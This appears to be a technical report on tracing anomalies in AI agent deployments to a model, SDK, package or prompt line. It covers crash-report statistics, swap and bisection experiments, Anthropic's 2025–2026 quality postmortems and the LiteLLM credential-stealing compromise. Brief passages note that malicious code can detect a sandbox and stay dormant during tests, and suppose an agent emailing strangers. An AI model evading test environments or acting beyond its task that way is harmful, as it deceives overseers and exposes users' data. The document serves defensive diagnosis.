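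Facebook's Minesweeper, a tool that finds patterns in crash and bug reports, merges near-duplicates in a similar way. *Scalable Statistical Root Cause Analysis on App Telemetry* (Murali, Yao et al., 2020) explains that the tool measures the overlap between two patterns by their Jaccard similarity, the number of reports that contain both patterns divided by the number that contain at least one. Engineers usually merge patterns with a similarity above 0.9, which removes 85% to 90% of them. Minesweeper then shows only the highest-scoring pattern from each cluster. This makes the list easier to read, but an operator looking for a bad package should keep the whole cluster, because a hidden pattern could contain the bad package.

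An update also divides the runs by date, so anything else that changed around the same time, such as the system prompt or the model's version label, splits them in nearly the same way as the new packages. If the operator updates some machines a few days before the others, they can compare runs with the old and new packages from the same days.

### Users, sessions and new versions

Fisher's test treats each run as independent evidence, but runs by one user or in one session often go wrong for the same reason. In an extreme case from 2007, malware repeatedly crashed the Windows desktop, and a single computer sent 27,000 reports to Windows Error Reporting, Microsoft's system for collecting error reports from about a billion computers. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes the case in its account of the system's first ten years.

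In the worked example, suppose one user with an unusual mailbox made 100 of the 3,000 runs with model B and SDK 1.5, and those 100 runs produced 45 of the 60 anomalies. Without that user's runs, the anomaly rate is 15 in 2,900, or about 0.5%. This is the same as the rate for model A, so the apparent fault would lie with that one mailbox.

Weaker dependence also matters. If each user makes *m* runs with the same components and the correlation between one user's runs is *ρ*, then *n* runs contain about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 50 runs per user and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,700 independent runs. The operator can allow for this by counting users with at least one anomaly instead of runs, or by using a permutation test that shuffles the component labels between users and keeps each user's runs together.

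New versions cause a different problem, because people don't use them in the same way as old ones. They may try a new model on tasks that the old one failed. Suppose that, with either model, 4% of difficult tasks and 0.5% of easy ones go wrong. If half of the new model's tasks are difficult but only a tenth of the old model's are, the new model will have an anomaly rate of 2.25% and the old one 0.85%. The new model's rate will be 2.6 times as high solely because a larger share of its tasks are difficult.

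Early users can also differ from later ones. Castelluccio and colleagues point out that most people who test Firefox before release are in the United States, so a crash that occurs on websites in languages other than English can go unnoticed until everyone has the new version. A low anomaly rate in a trial is therefore only weak evidence that a component is safe for other users.

People also watch a new version more closely and report more of what goes wrong. Applying the same automatic criterion to every run removes this bias for anomalies that a program can recognise. The operator can account for differences in the tasks by comparing runs of the same type from the same days, or by assigning versions to tasks at random.

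### Scores for ranking many components

Software engineers have long used similar counts to find bugs inside a single program. In spectrum-based fault localisation, a tool records which blocks of code ran in each test and ranks the blocks by how closely their use matches the failures. An operator can apply the same method to components and runs. A common score is the Ochiai coefficient:

Ochiai score = *a* / √(*F* × *n*₁)

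where *a* is the number of anomalous runs that used the component, *F* is the number of all anomalous runs, and *n*₁ is the number of all runs that used the component. The score is 1 if every run with the component was anomalous and no other run was. It is 0 if no anomalous run used the component.

*On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2007) illustrates this with a faulty function for sorting fractions, which swaps the numerators but not the denominators. Only one of six test inputs gives a wrong answer. The block that swaps the numerators ran in three of the six tests, including the failed one, so its score is 1/√(1 × 3), or 0.58. The other blocks score 0.50 or less.

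For the two worked examples, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.121 | 0.105 |
| SDK 1.5 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| Model B with SDK 1.5 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

The highest score correctly goes to model B in the first example and to the combination in the second. But the operator has to include the combination as a candidate, and the differences in score are small. In the first example, SDK 1.5 scores 0.054, also well above SDK 1.4, because the score does not adjust for the model. This ranking is a quick way to decide what to examine first, but the operator still has to make the comparisons within groups afterwards.

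Abreu and colleagues tested the Ochiai score on 120 faulty versions of seven small programs. It did better than the other scores they tried, but on average a programmer still had to inspect about 20% of the code, which would be 160 packages out of 800. About six failed runs were enough for the best results, while adding normal runs helped only sometimes. Each program had only one fault, so the results are little evidence about problems with several causes. Murali and colleagues cite a later study in which developers did not find such rankings useful in practice, especially for large programs.

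Contrast set mining, the method behind Mozilla's tool, looks for combinations as well as single features. A contrast set is a set of features such as "model B" or "model B and SDK 1.5", and its support *S* in a group is the share of that group's runs that have all those features. The method keeps a contrast set *X* if its support differs between the anomalous and normal runs by at least a chosen amount *δ*:

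|*S*(*X*, anomalous) − *S*(*X*, normal)| ≥ *δ*

The difference must also pass a chi-square test. In the first example, model B occurs in 73% of anomalous runs and 40% of normal ones, a difference of 33 percentage points. SDK 1.5 occurs in 64% and 50%, a difference of 14 points, so a *δ* of 15 points would eliminate it. The search starts with single features and then tries pairs and larger sets. It skips branches that are too rare to pass, and reports a larger set only if its rate differs from the rate expected from its parts.

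The choice of *δ* can cause a rare but harmful component to be missed. A malicious release that reached only a few machines might occur in 5% of anomalous runs and 0.5% of normal ones, a tenfold difference but only 4.5 percentage points. By contrast, ranking by percentage increase favours rare features whose counts are mostly noise. If a package occurs in just 20 runs and one of them is anomalous, its anomaly rate is 5%, more than four times the overall rate of 1.1%. But a harmless package would have at least one anomaly in 20 runs about one time in five.

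Qian and colleagues use Cohen's *h* as a compromise:

*h* = 2 × (arcsin √*p*₁ − arcsin √*p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups. A rise from 0.5% to 5% gives an *h* of 0.31, while a rise from 50% to 54.5% gives only 0.09. Their tool also reports a confidence interval, so that engineers can see how uncertain each difference is.

Minesweeper takes the order of events into account. It compares a test group of reports that have the problem with a control group that does not, and searches both for sequences of events. It then ranks each sequence by its F1 score, which combines two measures:

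precision = (test reports with the pattern) / (all reports with the pattern)

recall = (test reports with the pattern) / (all test reports)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An operator could use the same method on an agent's tool calls, for example to find that anomalies follow when the agent reads an attachment and then opens a browser. The method also works for single components. In the first example, model B's recall is 80/110, or 0.73. If the control group is a random sample of 110 normal runs, about 44 of them will have used model B, so its precision is 80/124, or 0.65, and its F1 is 0.68. SDK 1.5 has an F1 of 0.60. A run with model B has only a 2% chance of going wrong. The precision is much higher than that because the control group leaves out most of the normal runs.

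Murali and colleagues warn that a small group can be overlooked when all reports are counted together. They imagine 200 reports with a problem, five from Android phones and 195 from iPhones. All five Android reports show the same crash, but few of the iPhone reports do. Minesweeper tends to miss the Android crash unless an engineer limits the comparison to Android reports. For an agent, the equivalent is to repeat the search within each model or provider.

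### How crash-reporting systems found faulty components

Microsoft's engineers used WER to find faulty components that ordinary debugging had missed. In one case, many computers reported errors in a part of Windows that records system events. Of the affected computers, 96% had the same third-party driver, a far higher share than among all computers. Its developer then found a bug in the driver that was corrupting memory. The driver may not have been running when the errors appeared, so examining a single crash might not have revealed the bug. Microsoft also traced some errors to particular combinations of drivers, a real case of the interaction in the second worked example.

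Mozilla's tool linked one group of crashes to a family of AMD processors, which turned out to have a hardware fault, and another to an antivirus add-on. One crash was more common among people without an ad blocker. The developers suspect that a particular advertisement caused it, but the crash disappeared before they could check. When a run goes wrong because a protective component is missing, a rate ratio below 1 for that component is the useful clue.

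Minesweeper can analyse 10,000 reports in less than three minutes, which is fast enough to use during an incident. In one case, crashes of the Facebook app more than tripled within 24 hours of an update. An engineer used Minesweeper to compare 50,000 crashes from the new version with 50,000 from the old one, and in less than two minutes it linked the new crashes to older operating systems and empty data fields. This led engineers to a recent change in how the app encoded its data. In another case, Minesweeper linked complaints from users who couldn't delete their pending posts to a server error about permissions.

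Murali and colleagues report that Minesweeper is more than 85% accurate at identifying root causes. They based this figure on using it to link sudden increases in crashes that seemed to have the same cause, then checking how the developers had fixed them. In 29 of 34 linked pairs (85%), the same code change fixed both increases. This is good evidence that Minesweeper can recognise related problems, but it does not show how often the top pattern in its list is the cause.

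The closest thing to such a measure comes from checking findings against the eventual fix.

| | Facebook, 32 findings | Mozilla, 41 fixed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Directly helped to solve the problem | 12 | 19 |
| Fitted the solution but did not lead to it | 18 | 19 |
| Unhelpful or misleading | 2 | 3 |

In both studies, the tool was directly useful in fewer than half the cases and rarely misleading. These results may be too favourable. Qian and colleagues chose the highest-scoring findings, and Mozilla's sample includes only bugs where a developer had copied the tool's output into the bug report, which people are more likely to do when it looks useful.

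All these systems depend on sorting failures into groups with the same cause, and sorting mistakes can create false patterns. Mozilla's sorting program split the reports of one crash by the function in which it occurred, which depended on the brand of processor or graphics card. Each group then appeared to be linked to a brand, although the cause was a timing fault. WER wrongly split up to 37% of the error reports from a trial of Microsoft Office 2010, and wrongly combined up to 14% of the kernel crashes (crashes in the core of Windows) that it received in 2008. An operator who sorts anomalies by the tool or model that was running when they appeared could make the same mistake as Mozilla.

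### What is known about agents

The study of 385 agent faults by Shah and colleagues gives some idea of where to look first. They sorted the faults into 34 types and looked for links between symptoms and root causes. The strongest link was between dependency drift and installation errors. Dependency drift caused 26 of the 28 installation errors (93%) and 18 of 32 build errors.

Of the 24 faults in which the agent repeated steps, ignored its role or lost track of the conversation, 12 came from the way the software stored and updated the agent's state. This suggests that incompatible packages usually cause obvious failures before the agent starts work, while odd behaviour in a running agent is more often a reason to examine the harness. The most common cause of errors in communication with the model was a change in the provider's interface, which accounted for 10 of 22.

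These figures are shares of bug reports. Shah and colleagues did not count runs without problems, so their data can't show how often a given package or model causes trouble. The figures are also a poor guide to malicious packages, because attackers would try to make those install without errors and go unnoticed.

A search found no studies that compare anomaly rates across models, SDK versions and packages. The closest work is *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which applies spectrum-based fault localisation to systems of several cooperating agents. Its tool, FAMAS, repeats a failed task several times, uses a language model to turn each log into a list of actions, and scores each action by how often it recurs in the failed and successful attempts. FAMAS identified the responsible action in only 29.35% of 184 recorded failures, though this was better than the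 12 other methods tested.

FAMAS looks for a bad action, such as a web search with the wrong terms. It repeats the task on the same system, so it has no runs with a different model or package to compare. Huo and colleagues describe several other tools for tracing agent failures, which also look for the faulty step within a run. Finding that step shows which tool or model call to examine, but a bad search might come from the model, the system prompt or a package that altered the query.

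Nobody has measured how well this kind of counting works on an agent's stack, and the experience with crashes may not carry over directly. A crash is usually unmistakable, but whether an agent's behaviour counts as an anomaly depends on the criterion used, and an anomaly can disappear when the task is repeated. Mozilla also had about 500,000 crash reports a week for a single version of Firefox. An operator with 110 anomalies can detect a component that makes anomalies four times as frequent, as in the worked example, but would probably miss one that makes them 25% more frequent.

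## Confirming the cause by changing one component at a time

Counting past anomalies gives the operator a list of possible causes, but it can't rule out a cause that nobody recorded. The operator can do that with a swap experiment, by replaying the same tasks with one component changed and the rest of the stack held fixed, then comparing the anomaly rates.

Reading the log of a failed run is no substitute for changing one component and running the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. It cites an earlier study in which verification failures were also common in successful runs. The paper covers causes in an agent's history, such as a misleading message, and calls for restoring the agent's exact state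 and continuing the run with only the suspected cause changed. The same reasoning applies to a package or a model.

### Setting up a swap

1. Choose the tasks and fix the criterion for an anomaly.
2. Rebuild the original stack in a sandbox from the run record, and check that the fields match.
3. Make a copy that differs only in the suspect component.
4. Run every task several times on both stacks, alternating between them so that a change at the provider affects both.
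5. Compare the anomaly rates, task by task where possible.
6. Repeat the swap from the other side. If adding the new version to the old stack causes anomalies, removing it from the new stack should stop them.

Step 6 matters when a fault occurs only if two components run together. In the earlier example, anomalies rose only when model B ran with SDK 1.5. An operator who added SDK 1.5 to a stack with model A would see no change and might wrongly rule out the SDK. Putting SDK 1.4 back into the stack with model B would remove the extra anomalies.

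The sandbox needs fake credentials and a test mailbox, because an agent that once emailed a stranger may do it again. It also needs the files as they were when the original run began. Playing back recorded tool responses is easier than running working copies of the tools, but the recording stops being useful once the agent makes a call that the original run didn't. Sometimes the operator can't change one package alone. For example, if SDK 1.5 needs a newer `http-client` than SDK 1.4 accepts, the operator has to test the two changes together.

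A failed run that succeeds when the operator replays it with the older SDK might also have succeeded with the newer one. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, therefore scores every replayed change against a placebo at the same step. In a component swap, replays on the unchanged stack serve as the placebo. They are essential if the operator chose the tasks because they had failed, since some of those failures were due to chance and the tasks will fail less often when rerun on any stack.

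The operator must also decide how much of the run to repeat. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that rerunning a whole task is costly and hard to interpret, because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits the model's input at one decision, and compares the model's choices. This works well for testing a suspect prompt or model, but not for a package that corrupted data early in the run, because the fixed steps already contain the corrupted data.

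### Sample sizes for rare faults

A fault that appears in a share *p* of runs stays hidden through *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the operator needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Anomaly rate with the faulty component | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one anomaly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if a healthy stack never produces the anomaly, so that a single one is enough to implicate the component. If there are background anomalies, the operator has to compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. At the usual 5% significance level, a 95% chance of detecting the difference takes roughly

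*n* = 13 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs of each version. Telling model B's 2% from model A's 0.5% would take about 1,420 runs of each, nearly ten times the 149 needed with no background.

A narrow criterion can therefore save a lot of work. An agent may almost never email an address that does not appear in the task unless the fault is present, whereas users are often dissatisfied for other reasons. Replaying tasks that often trigger the fault also helps. If a fault appears in 2% of all runs but in half the replays of one task, five replays of that task give more than a 95% chance of seeing it.

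### Bisecting a lockfile change

If anomalies begin after an update that changed 64 packages, bisection can find the package responsible in six experiments, instead of the 64 needed to test each package separately. The operator installs the new versions of 32 packages, leaves the other 32 at their old versions and runs the tasks. If the anomaly appears, the cause is among the 32 updated packages; otherwise, it is among the other 32. Each round halves the list, so six rounds leave one package. When several updates might be responsible, the operator can first bisect the stored lockfiles to find which update introduced the anomaly.

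At an anomaly rate of 2% and no background, six rounds of 149 runs total 894. But in any round where the half under test contains the bad package, there is a 5% risk that the package causes no anomaly and the operator wrongly clears it. If the tested half contains it in all six rounds, the overall risk is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Keeping the overall risk below 5% takes 237 runs per round, or 1,422 in total.

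The operator can use fewer runs by alternating between the two halves and stopping at the first anomaly. The half with the faulty package needs 50 runs on average to produce an anomaly, so a round takes about 100 runs and the whole search about 600. If the anomaly never occurs without the faulty package, this method can't rule out the half that contains it, though a round may last much longer than average. Whichever method the operator uses, the last step is to install the identified package alone on the old stack and check whether the anomaly returns.

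### Delta debugging for faults that need two changes

Simple bisection fails if the anomaly requires two new packages that fall in different halves. Neither half causes the anomaly on its own, although the full update does. An operator who tests only one half in each round won't notice this. They will rule out that half, search the other and identify the wrong package.

When neither half of the packages causes the anomaly alone, the operator can use delta debugging. The operator installs all of the second half and bisects the first to find the package there that the fault depends on, then keeps that package installed and bisects the second half. For 64 packages, this takes two tests to check the halves separately and five more in each half. At 149 runs per test, the 12 tests take 1,788 runs. Some combinations won't install because of version conflicts, and the operator then has to divide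 the list differently.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility between interacting causes. It resamples individual steps of an agent's run, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and estimates Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. For the stack with model B and SDK 1.5, this method would attribute 0.75 of the 1.5 percentage point increase to each component. That is a fair summary of their contributions, but it could mislead someone planning a repair, because replacing either component would remove the whole increase.

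### Removing lines from a prompt

Operators can look for a harmful prompt line by ablation, as xAI did after Grok's antisemitic posts. In a 200-line prompt, they can remove blocks first and then single lines, as in bisection.

Prompt lines often overlap in meaning. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing, so both will look harmless. Adding each suspect line separately to a prompt that works well can reveal its effect. Small effects take many runs to measure. If a line lowers the success rate from 70% to 67%, the formula above gives about 6,200 runs of each version. Running the same tasks with both prompts reduces the number needed, because hard tasks then count against both. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends such item-by-item comparisons for this reason.

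### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. The company started investigating in late August and found three separate faults in its serving stack.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

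Some customers fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. A customer who tested the service with 50 messages in one conversation could have received 50 bad answers or none. The rate of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout on Bedrock by 18 September.

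Starting on 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU processors occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

The remaining fault came from a compiler, the program that translates the model's software into instructions for the processor. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most probable, so the engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround,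 believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

This bug was very hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It rolled back the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after complaints that fitted the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution.

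Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

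A customer's model name, SDK and lockfile could all have stayed the same throughout. The customer could still have run a useful test by switching platforms and sending the same requests through Bedrock, since neither the output corruption nor the compiler bug affected outside platforms. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, however, the customer would have needed 373 requests, each in a new conversation, for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, compared with 18 requests at a rate of 16%.

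### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company could immediately confirm that its API and inference software were unaffected, which left the harness. Investigators traced the reports to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

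On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program look frozen. Users found the results less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model kept working but lost the reasons for what it had already done. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

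On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt line that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. When engineers investigated, they removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It has not said how many tasks the evaluation contained, so readers can't judge how precise the 3% is.

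The reasoning bug took more than a week to find and confirm. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The bug appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour, so replaying a task without a pause would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use the exact version customers have.

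### What a recorded version number would have revealed

Claude Code's release notes mention only one of the three changes. The table compares Anthropic's account with Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) and, for the 20 April release, with a copy of the notes that Anthropic published on GitHub.

| Date | Change | Release | In the release notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort lowered | 2.1.68 | Yes, for Max and Team subscribers using Opus 4.6 |
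| 26 March | Reasoning bug added | 2.1.84 or 2.1.85 | No |
| 7 April | Default effort restored | 2.1.94 | Yes, but not for Pro and Max subscribers |
| 10 April | Reasoning bug fixed | 2.1.101 | No |
| 16 April | Length limits added | 2.1.111 or 2.1.112 | No |
| 20 April | Length limits removed | 2.1.116 | No |

A reader looking for the reasoning fix could have picked the wrong entry, because the notes for 2.1.101 describe a different bug that made large sessions lose context when users resumed them. The notes and the postmortem also give different dates for when the effort setting returned to normal. According to Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.117, Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 stayed on medium until that release, about two weeks after the postmortem's date of 7 April. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) confirms this. An operator who relied on the postmortem's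 date would have put some runs in the wrong group.

With a recorded version number, the operator could still have grouped runs by release, found the releases with more anomalies and reinstalled an older one for a swap. The operator could also have looked up the system prompt that came with that version. Piebald (2026), a software company, keeps an archive of Claude Code's system prompts, which covered 216 versions by June, and adds each new release within minutes.

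The outgoing requests contained much better evidence. Claude Code sent the effort level as a parameter, used an API header to request that old reasoning be deleted, and included the length limits in the prompt text. A proxy recording these requests would have captured all three changes. Claude Code has been able to log complete requests and responses itself since version 2.1.111.

The same version of Claude Code can also behave differently for different users because it downloads feature flags, settings that turn functions on or off without a new release. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, that makes every flag use its built-in default. Setting it for the runs before and after a swap removes this source of variation, but the tested setup may then differ from what users were running.

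InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching before it edited towards editing first. An audit of logs can detect such a change, but finding the cause requires swapping a component. InfoQ also reports that a user found brevity instructions in the prompt after their announced removal and got better results with a script that countered them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script countered five problems at once and the user judged the results without a controlled comparison.

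### Why the causes looked like random variation

The two investigations involved different layers, so different swaps would have exposed the faults.

| Fault | What the client could see | A swap that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | Worse answers only | The same requests through Bedrock or Vertex AI, each in a new conversation |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | Stray characters and syntax errors | The same requests through Bedrock or Vertex AI |
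| Compiler bug, 2025 | Worse answers only | The same requests through Bedrock or Vertex AI, at busy times |
| Lower effort, 2026 | A parameter in the request; the release notes | The same version with effort set to high |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | A header in the request | An older version, with an idle hour in the session |
| Length limits, 2026 | The prompt text | The same version without the line, or an older version |

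Reinstalling an older version of Claude Code would have made no difference in 2025, nor would switching to Bedrock in 2026. An operator who doesn't know which layer is at fault can try these two broad changes, to the harness version and the provider, before testing individual parts.

In both cases the faults overlapped, and each affected a different share of users at different times, so some users saw nothing wrong while others had constant trouble. Fixing one fault didn't stop the complaints, which made the correct diagnosis look wrong. Because the faults began on different dates, no single date separated good behaviour from bad.

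Operators should count different symptoms separately before they start swapping components, because a fault with its own symptom can be detected in far fewer runs. Suppose three faults each cause anomalies in 1% of runs, and another 1% of runs go wrong for ordinary reasons. Removing one fault lowers the total from 4% to 3%, and confirming that drop takes about 8,800 runs of each version. But if the fault has a symptom that healthy runs never show, such as Thai words in English answers, 299 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's corrupted output was the easiest of the three serving faults to recognise for this reason.

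Both accounts come from Anthropic, which caused the faults and alone could run the decisive tests on its servers. But its findings are consistent with those of Jarmak, who reviewed 164 scholarly works as well as reports from practitioners and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

### Failures that persist when the model or harness changes

Some failures persist when one component is changed. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 agent configurations combining 15 models and seven harnesses. Its system generates new tasks from existing benchmarks, runs the agents on them, and uses a language model to explain what went wrong. It collected 1,244 explained failures and grouped those with similar causes.

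Nine pairs of configurations differed only in the model version or only in the harness. Four of these pairs (44%) shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%). So a mistake that persists after a change of harness may come from the model, and one that persists after a change of model may come from the harness or the task. This evidence is thin because the same configurations occur in several pairs, and one harness ran out of time in 46% of its attempts, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. Two of the pairs that shared a group of failures differed only in the harness, and one of them no longer shared a group when Huang and colleagues looked only at completed attempts.

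They also replayed a fixed set of tasks on different configurations, which is much closer to a real swap. Each configuration had 18 matched trials. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had different outcomes in seven trials, with one model doing better in six and the other in one. If the models were equally good, each of those seven would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would happen in 16 of 128 cases, a p-value of 0.125. Two other model-version swaps gave p-values of 0.38 and 0.45, and a harness swap gave 0.73. None of these experiments showed a clear difference, but 18 trials could have revealed only a very large one.

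ProbeAgent's most useful test changes the task and keeps the agent the same. It builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format, then checks whether the agent repeats the mistake. For 48 of the 119 explanations tested (40%), the mistake recurred in no sibling. It recurred in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings for only 20 (17%). Many explanations that seem convincing for one failed run therefore don't predict what the agent does on similar tasks. Some of the 48 may still be correct, because with three attempts at each of three siblings, a mistake that the agent makes 20% of the time would not appear at all about 13% of the time.

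An operator can first use sibling tasks to check whether there is a lasting fault, then swap one component at a time to find which one the fault depends on.

### What a swap cannot settle

An operator can't rerun a task on a model that is no longer available. On 4 March 2026, a Claude Code release lowered the default effort, removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the model list for customers of Anthropic's own API, and moved anyone who had selected them to Opus 4.6. A Max subscriber who had been using one of the removed models therefore got a new model and a new effort setting in the same update. They could restore the old effort setting for a test but not the old model, at least within Claude Code. Once a model is unavailable everywhere, the operator has only old run records and stored test results. Operators who run open-weight models themselves can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the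 weights.

Faults that depend on load may disappear in a lightly loaded sandbox. The compiler bug of 2025 appeared only at particular batch sizes, so a faulty system could have given good answers when tasks were replayed under light load. To reduce this risk, the operator can repeat the test at the times of day when the anomalies occurred, or randomly assign a share of live, low-risk tasks to each version. Even Anthropic, with full access to its servers, reverted the change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault on that model.

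Malicious code can stay inactive during tests. It might activate only on a certain date, on a real customer's network or with a valid password, and a sandbox full of fake credentials is fairly easy to detect. The figure of 149 runs is valid only if the component misbehaves as often in the sandbox as in normal use. If the code can detect the sandbox, additional clean runs, even 10,000 of them, add no evidence that the component is safe. A swap that produces the anomaly is still good evidence against a component, but when an operator suspects sabotage, only examining the code can rule the component out.

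## Responding when a component is suspected

Operators often have to act on a suspicion, because a swap experiment can take hundreds of runs and a faulty component keeps doing damage until someone removes it. If the suspected component is a package that steals credentials, removing it still leaves the attacker with the credentials already stolen. Operators faced both problems in March 2026 with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway and Python library that programs use to call models from many providers.

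### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, an open-source security scanner they had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning its version, so it picked up a malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for PyPI and the container registries, so the scanner could read passwords it did not need. The attackers used these passwords to upload two releases straight to PyPI, leaving the source code on GitHub untouched.

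Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets, encrypted what they found and sent it to servers named to resemble legitimate companies. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup file, so its code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

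A mistake in that startup file exposed the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the package reached one of the company's machines as a transitive dependency of a tool-server plug-in for the Cursor coding agent. The startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine crashed. Trend Micro describes the same symptoms on other companies' production systems, where processors ran at full load and containers ran out of memory. Callum McMahon reported the malware to PyPI after using Claude to help confirm it in an isolated container, according to Willison's *26th March 2026* (2026). FutureSearch's first warning covered only version 1.82.8. At 12:30 the company added 1.82.7, which had no startup file.

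LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists four groups that the malicious releases did not affect: customers of LiteLLM's cloud service, people who had installed from the GitHub source, anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, and users of the official Docker image, which pinned its dependencies. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) had version ranges that allowed the malicious releases. A project was still safe if it installed from a lockfile that predated those releases.

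FutureSearch also considers developers safe if they installed 1.82.7 but never loaded the gateway module. However, according to the official advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), the code runs when a program imports any module from the package. Because these accounts disagree, it is safer to follow Datadog Security Labs, which advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed either version as compromised.

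### How long the releases were available

The maintainers put the exposure at "about 40 minutes". FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and says PyPI blocked the package at 11:25. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published nine days after the attack, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. That puts the quarantine at 13:11, counting from the first upload.

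PyPI's figure of 152 minutes deserves the most trust, because its administrators imposed the quarantine. They received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the package would already have been blocked if the shorter estimates were right. The download counts also support PyPI's figure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which over 152 minutes is about 780 a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's usual rate of 1,700 installations a minute. Over 40 minutes, the same total would be almost 3,000 a minute, far more than the usual rate for all versions together.

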